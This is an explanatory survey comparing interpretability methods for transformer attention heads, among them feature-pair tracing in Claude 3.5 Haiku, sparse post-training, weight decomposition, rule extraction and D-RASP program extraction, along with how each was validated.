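All 40,000 scores between 200 kinds of query and 200 kinds of key now follow from 900 numbers, one for each pair of features. If the head treated one combination specially, such as curly brackets at depth 7, that combination would need its own feature, because a sum of these numbers couldn't express it.

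A made-up head adds 6 to the attention score when a query and key match in depth and 3 when they match in type. K-means with two clusters groups its four keys by depth, the more prominent property.

| Key | Score | Weight | Weight after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same depth, same type | 9 | 0.950 | 0.499 |
| Same depth, other type | 6 | 0.047 | 0.499 |
| Other depth, same type | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
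| Other depth, other type | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The original head strongly prefers the first key to the second. The clustered head can't, because both keys have the same label.

Clusters do better when one property dominates. In the bracket model that Friedman and colleagues clustered, the second head finds a bracket mainly by its depth, and a list of depths is easier to read than a sum over pairs of features. But even in this model, the clusters obscured differences in a second property, the bracket's position.

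### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In a language model nobody hands the investigator a list of properties, so the features usually come from a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i \approx c + \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a,$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(x_i)$ is its strength at that position (usually zero), and $c$ is a constant. Because the attention score is the dot product of $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$, multiplying out gives

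$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\, M_{ab} + \text{terms with } c, \qquad M_{ab} = (W_Q d_a) \cdot (W_K d_b).$$

Adding terms for what the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct makes the sum exact. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, the matrix $M$ comes from the weights and the feature directions, and the text determines only the strengths. $M$ is therefore a case table with features in place of clusters, except that a position can use several rows or columns at once, each with its own strength.

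It also has about 604 million entries per head for a GPT-2 autoencoder with 24,576 features, so the approach depends on most of those entries being unimportant.

Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) tested this on three layers of GPT-2 small in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained 2,400 features for queries and 2,400 for keys, and judged them mainly by how well they reproduced the attention pattern, which k-means does not use. They then trained a mask that switched off pairs of features where doing so left the pattern intact. Of the mask's roughly 69 million entries for a layer's twelve heads, between 25,000 and 51,000 stayed on, and the patterns remained accurate.

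Part of that reduction occurred because between 80% and 95% of the features were never active. The remaining pairs are still too numerous to read through, and many of them seemed hard to interpret. One pair that made sense links a query feature active on a large number of tokens to a key feature active only on the marker at the start of the text. A head that attends to that marker moves no useful information, so the query feature may serve to turn the head off.

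More recent evidence also suggests that each head uses few features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) rewrites attention scores in a basis obtained by singular value decomposition. On 128 prompts where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right name, a few terms were enough to reconstruct most heads' scores. Scores in Pythia, another family of language models, are similarly sparse.

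### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic applied feature pairs to a commercial language model. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added these pairs to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the next word. Earlier graphs took the attention pattern as given, so they could show that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there.

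The new method needs a sparse autoencoder at every layer. For each connection between features in neighbouring layers, it calculates how much each head contributes, then lists the feature pairs that produce that head's score in order of size.

In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to continue a passage about visits to Aunt Sally after a second "Aunt". The heads that carry "Sally" forward appear to combine a general search for names with a narrower search for the names of aunts and uncles. To check this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features in those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

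A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" illustrates the objection to single labels. At the second "Mary", a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary". Query and key features for the names of aunts and uncles also interact, independently of the first pair. Both interactions add to the attention score for "Sue", while cross terms between the two pairs contribute little. A cluster containing "Sue" might get the right score, but the table would not show that two separate interactions produced it.

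The least expected result is that the model seems to check whether a banana is yellow without first working out a banana's colour and then comparing. One group of heads scores highly when the colour in the query suits the object in the key, and another group when it doesn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads' queries, the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

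These interventions are good evidence about particular prompts, but they don't measure how much of the model's attention the features explain overall. Kamath and colleagues list several gaps. The method explains scores, but attention depends on how the scores at different positions compete, and finding the important inhibitory effects still requires manual inspection. Some influences come from the part of a vector that the autoencoder can't reconstruct, which hid how the model had recognised the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They also didn't account for position, so their account doesn't explain how the model would choose the latest of several aunts.

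Steering the model required changing roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. The researchers suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one takes over. If so, an explanation of one head, by clusters or by features, could be correct and still wrongly predict what happens when that head is disabled.

### Isolating one property by subtraction

An autoencoder may divide vectors in ways that don't suit attention. Lee and colleagues avoid it by choosing a property in advance. For each query $q$ they take one key $k^+$ that matches it in this property and another key $k^-$ that doesn't, and compute

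$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^T\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^T\big].$$

If the two keys are alike in all other respects, the other properties contribute equally to both averages and cancel. Singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that encode the property in queries and in keys. The number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property occupies.

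They first tried this on single heads trained to match two known properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions whenever the head had enough room for both properties. When it didn't, the head represented them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and the subtraction didn't separate them cleanly. Nobody knows how often this happens in the heads of large models.

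In the large models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits or vehicles, took up a single dimension. Other heads answer questions like "Which box is the jam in?" after a text assigning nine objects to boxes. These heads use both the jam's place in the list, which takes two or three dimensions, and the identity of the word, which takes nine or ten. Swapping both components between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping the category components in the list task moved only some of the attention, so the category heads must also rely on something else.

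Within these few dimensions, the keys form visible clusters, one per category or list position, and the queries line up with them. Clusters and features may therefore be more compatible than the argument from 200 labels suggests. One could isolate a property first and then cluster only the part of each vector that encodes it, which would give a short table for each property. The tables would still have to cover every property that matters, and Lee and colleagues' method finds only the properties that someone thought to look for. In one example, they divided each token's score between list position and word identity, and the two did not account for all of it.

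### Training away most of the connections

Even a correct list of features is hard to use if dozens of heads each move a little information. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain a finished model to attend less. They add a gate $g_{ij}$ to every connection, so that the head adds up

$$\sum_j g_{ij} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

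Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a set target. While the loss meets this target, the pressure to close gates increases.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections under a target that allowed its loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44% under a target that allowed a rise from 2.25 to 2.29. On texts of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, a head keeps fewer than ten connections on average, so most queries receive nothing from it.

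The reduction simplifies explanations of whole tasks. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and nine in the sparse version to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter when copying a string. Across their tasks, explanations of the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When the task was to give the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

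A short list of connections shows where information moves but not why a given query and key match. To explain the matches, Draye and colleagues returned to features, but only for GPT-2, because training the necessary transcoders for OLMo-7B would have required too many resources. Their explanation also describes the retrained model rather than the original, an objection that applied to codebooks too. They trained the new model to imitate the original's predictions, but closing more than 99% of its connections probably changed some of its methods. They warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

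### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, keep the original model and divide its weights instead of its vectors. They write each weight matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write to one direction. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix.

One layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters used 15 query parts and 48 key parts. These form 720 pairs across all the layer's heads, not many more than the 256 cells HeadLens shows for a single head. One key part is active on "it" and one query part on verbs such as "is", so together they detect phrases like "it is". Another pair, used on nearly every token, produces high scores for recent positions. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens.

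That last pair operates in several heads at once. A separate table for each head would describe the same behaviour several times without showing that it has one source. Every method that analyses heads separately, including clustering, has this problem.

The check on faithfulness is unusually strict. For each input, training marks some parts as unnecessary, then removes them in the combinations that do the most damage, and the output still has to be preserved. This makes it hard to overlook a part that matters only in combination with others.

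### Rules for attention features in GPT-2

Lists of feature pairs don't show what a head does with them. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn them into rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for the earlier tokens that activate each output feature.

Two scores determine a rule. The attention score of a feature pair, $M_{ab}$, measures how strongly query feature $a$ draws attention to key feature $b$. The value score measures how much key feature $b$ promotes the output feature once it receives attention.

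If a key feature's attention score and value score are both positive, the result is a skip-gram rule, which requires one token somewhere before another. For example, one first-layer feature is active when the current token is "then" and "If" comes earlier in the text. An absence rule arises when another key feature has a higher attention score but a negative value score. One feature is normally active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but is suppressed if "twitter" also appears. A counting rule depends on how often a token has occurred, as with a feature that tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times.

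"Twitter" suppresses the web-address feature by drawing attention away from "://", the token that would have activated it. "Twitter" has the higher attention score (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is only −0.007 against 0.119, so it hardly opposes the feature directly. A cluster table contains similar information, since any higher entry in the same row is a possible competitor, but readers also need the values to know what that competitor contributes.

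To find rules, the researchers chose 10,000 promising pairs for each output feature and ranked them by their effect on its activation. About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well. At that rate, the 2,048 output features of one head would need about 200,000 rules. The fit was worse in higher layers, where features also needed more rules. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may partly explain this.

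The test was also lenient because it checked only whether a feature was active, and it compared the texts that activated the feature most with random texts that didn't activate it at all. Such a sample rarely includes near misses like a web address containing "twitter", so a skip-gram rule that ignores the exception would score only slightly worse.

Exceptions seem to be common. A key feature that draws attention away in this way is called a distractor. The paper reports in one place that over a fourth of first-layer features have a distractor, and in another that over a third do. The share grows in higher layers, and most features overall have one. These figures count distractors that the weights allow, regardless of how often they occur in text. Between 5% and 25% of examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. Inserting the distracting word at the start of a text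 lowered the feature's activation, and adding more copies lowered it further.

Each rule also assumes that a single feature at each position determines the score, so the rules can't yet express scores that depend on several. For example, "if" might score lower when it is far away, and its score would then depend on the balance between a pair of word features and a pair of position features.

### Programs with tables over tokens and positions

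Huang and colleagues translate whole transformers into D-RASP, a version of RASP, which is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Unlike Transformer Programs, their method works on ordinary models, and unlike L*, it follows the model's own operations.

Layer normalisation, used in most transformers, makes an exact translation difficult. It divides each vector by its own spread before a component uses it, so the result doesn't split neatly into separate contributions. Huang and colleagues replace this division with multiplication by fixed numbers. If the replacement doesn't change the model's behaviour, the translation is exact.

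In the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $e_{w_i} + p_i$, the sum of a vector for its token $w_i$ and a vector for its position. Multiplying out the score gives four terms,

$$s_{ij} = T^{1}[w_i, w_j] + T^{2}[w_i, j] + T^{3}[i, w_j] + T^{4}[i, j],$$

where, for example, $T^{1}[w, w'] = (W_Q e_w) \cdot (W_K e_{w'})$. Each $T$ is a finite table with tokens or positions as its rows and columns. Nobody has to cluster anything, because tokens and positions are discrete from the start. The saving from separate properties appears here as well. With 150 tokens and 150 positions, the four tables have 90,000 entries, whereas one table over all combinations of token and position would have about 506 million.

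In later layers, the rows and columns still stand for tokens or positions, but the input may mix several of them. If an earlier head has averaged over several tokens, the score is a weighted combination of table entries. The score corresponds to a single entry only when earlier heads have each picked out a single token.

The clearest example is a model that copies strings without repeated tokens. Its first table favours the position just before the query, so each position records the token before it. The second favours the position whose recorded token matches the current one, and the head copies the token at that position. This is an induction head, which the procedure found automatically.

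The exact translation of a deep model is far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model translated to 56 lines and a four-layer model to 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues remove lines that don't affect the output, and replace the remaining tables with simple ones, such as "key equals query", where this preserves the output. This reduced both programs to three lines. The simplified program must match the original on 90% of inputs, and an input counts as a match only if the program gives the same answers as the original at every position scored in training.

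For Dyck languages, they used a single type of bracket with maximum depths of 2, 3, 4 and 12. The program for depth 4 attends equally to every position, so its selection table is empty. This gives the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers, and a second step compares them. Another opening bracket is allowed if

$$\#\text{open} - \#\text{close} < 4 \cdot \#\text{start},$$

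where each # is a count and there is one start marker. A closing bracket is allowed if more brackets have opened than closed, and the string may end if the two numbers are equal. The programs for depths 2 and 12 were more complicated variants. Depth 3 failed because the model couldn't do without its original layer normalisation.

This is a complete and readable algorithm, unlike the 16 clusters of the earlier bracket model. But the task is easier, because with only one type of bracket, a model never has to find the partner of a closing bracket. We can therefore infer little from this result about the head that Friedman and colleagues clustered.

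Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150 to see how success in extracting a program relates to performance on longer inputs. Among the models they selected for algorithmic tasks, they extracted a program from every one that stayed accurate on the longest strings and from none of the others. For formal languages, they extracted programs from nine of the 14 models that generalised and from none of the three that didn't.

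They conclude that models which fail on longer inputs probably don't contain a short program. That is plausible, but decompilation also failed on five models that did generalise, so a failure doesn't prove that there is no such program. The link between generalising and yielding a program is also looser than the first results suggest. When they retrained with ten random starts per task, all ten models that learned to copy strings with unique pairs of tokens generalised, but only seven yielded programs. On another task, two models yielded programs although none of the ten generalised.

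Six models were nearly perfect on strings of familiar lengths but poor on longer ones. Restricting the comparison to familiar lengths helped with three of them. The resulting programs do not match the models on longer strings, so they would not explain the failures there. The method is therefore least helpful on unfamiliar inputs, where an investigator who wants to predict a model's mistakes would need it most.

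### How these methods compare with clustering

| Method | What is discrete | How researchers checked it | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of keys and queries | A label for each key and query | Running the clustered model on familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Small transformers trained for the tests |
| Feature pairs | Which features are active, though their strengths vary | Changing features on chosen prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
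| Contrastive covariances | The property chosen in advance | Swapping components between keys | Llama 3.1-8B |
| Sparse post-training | Whether a connection exists | Comparing loss and benchmark scores with the original's | OLMo-7B |
| Splitting the weights | Which parts an input needs | Removing the other parts in the most damaging combinations | 67 million parameters |
| Rules | Whether features are present | Predicting when an output feature is active | GPT-2 small |
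| D-RASP | Tokens, positions and lines of code | Comparing answers, including on inputs up to three times the training length | Four layers |

Of these methods, only clustering can reduce any head, at any layer, to a fixed and finite table. D-RASP comes close, but its tables act on mixtures in later layers. The feature methods give up a finite table to handle combinations, and a reader has to judge how strong a feature must be to count as present.

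If changing a feature changes the answer, that feature matters on that prompt, but this doesn't show that the listed features are sufficient. Running a simplified model in place of the original can test whether they are. This test also works for feature methods. Wynrow and Sharkey put their reconstructed attention patterns back into GPT-2 and recovered almost all of the performance lost when the patterns are removed, but they didn't compare results on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text.

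Researchers have run the stricter checks on the smaller models. Friedman and colleagues and Huang and colleagues could test unfamiliar depths or lengths because they had designed the tasks and knew the right answers. Nobody has a comparable list of what Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads ought to do, and its training text is so varied that it is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar. So although researchers have used feature methods to find readable interactions in larger models, they haven't yet shown that those interactions predict the model's attention on new inputs.
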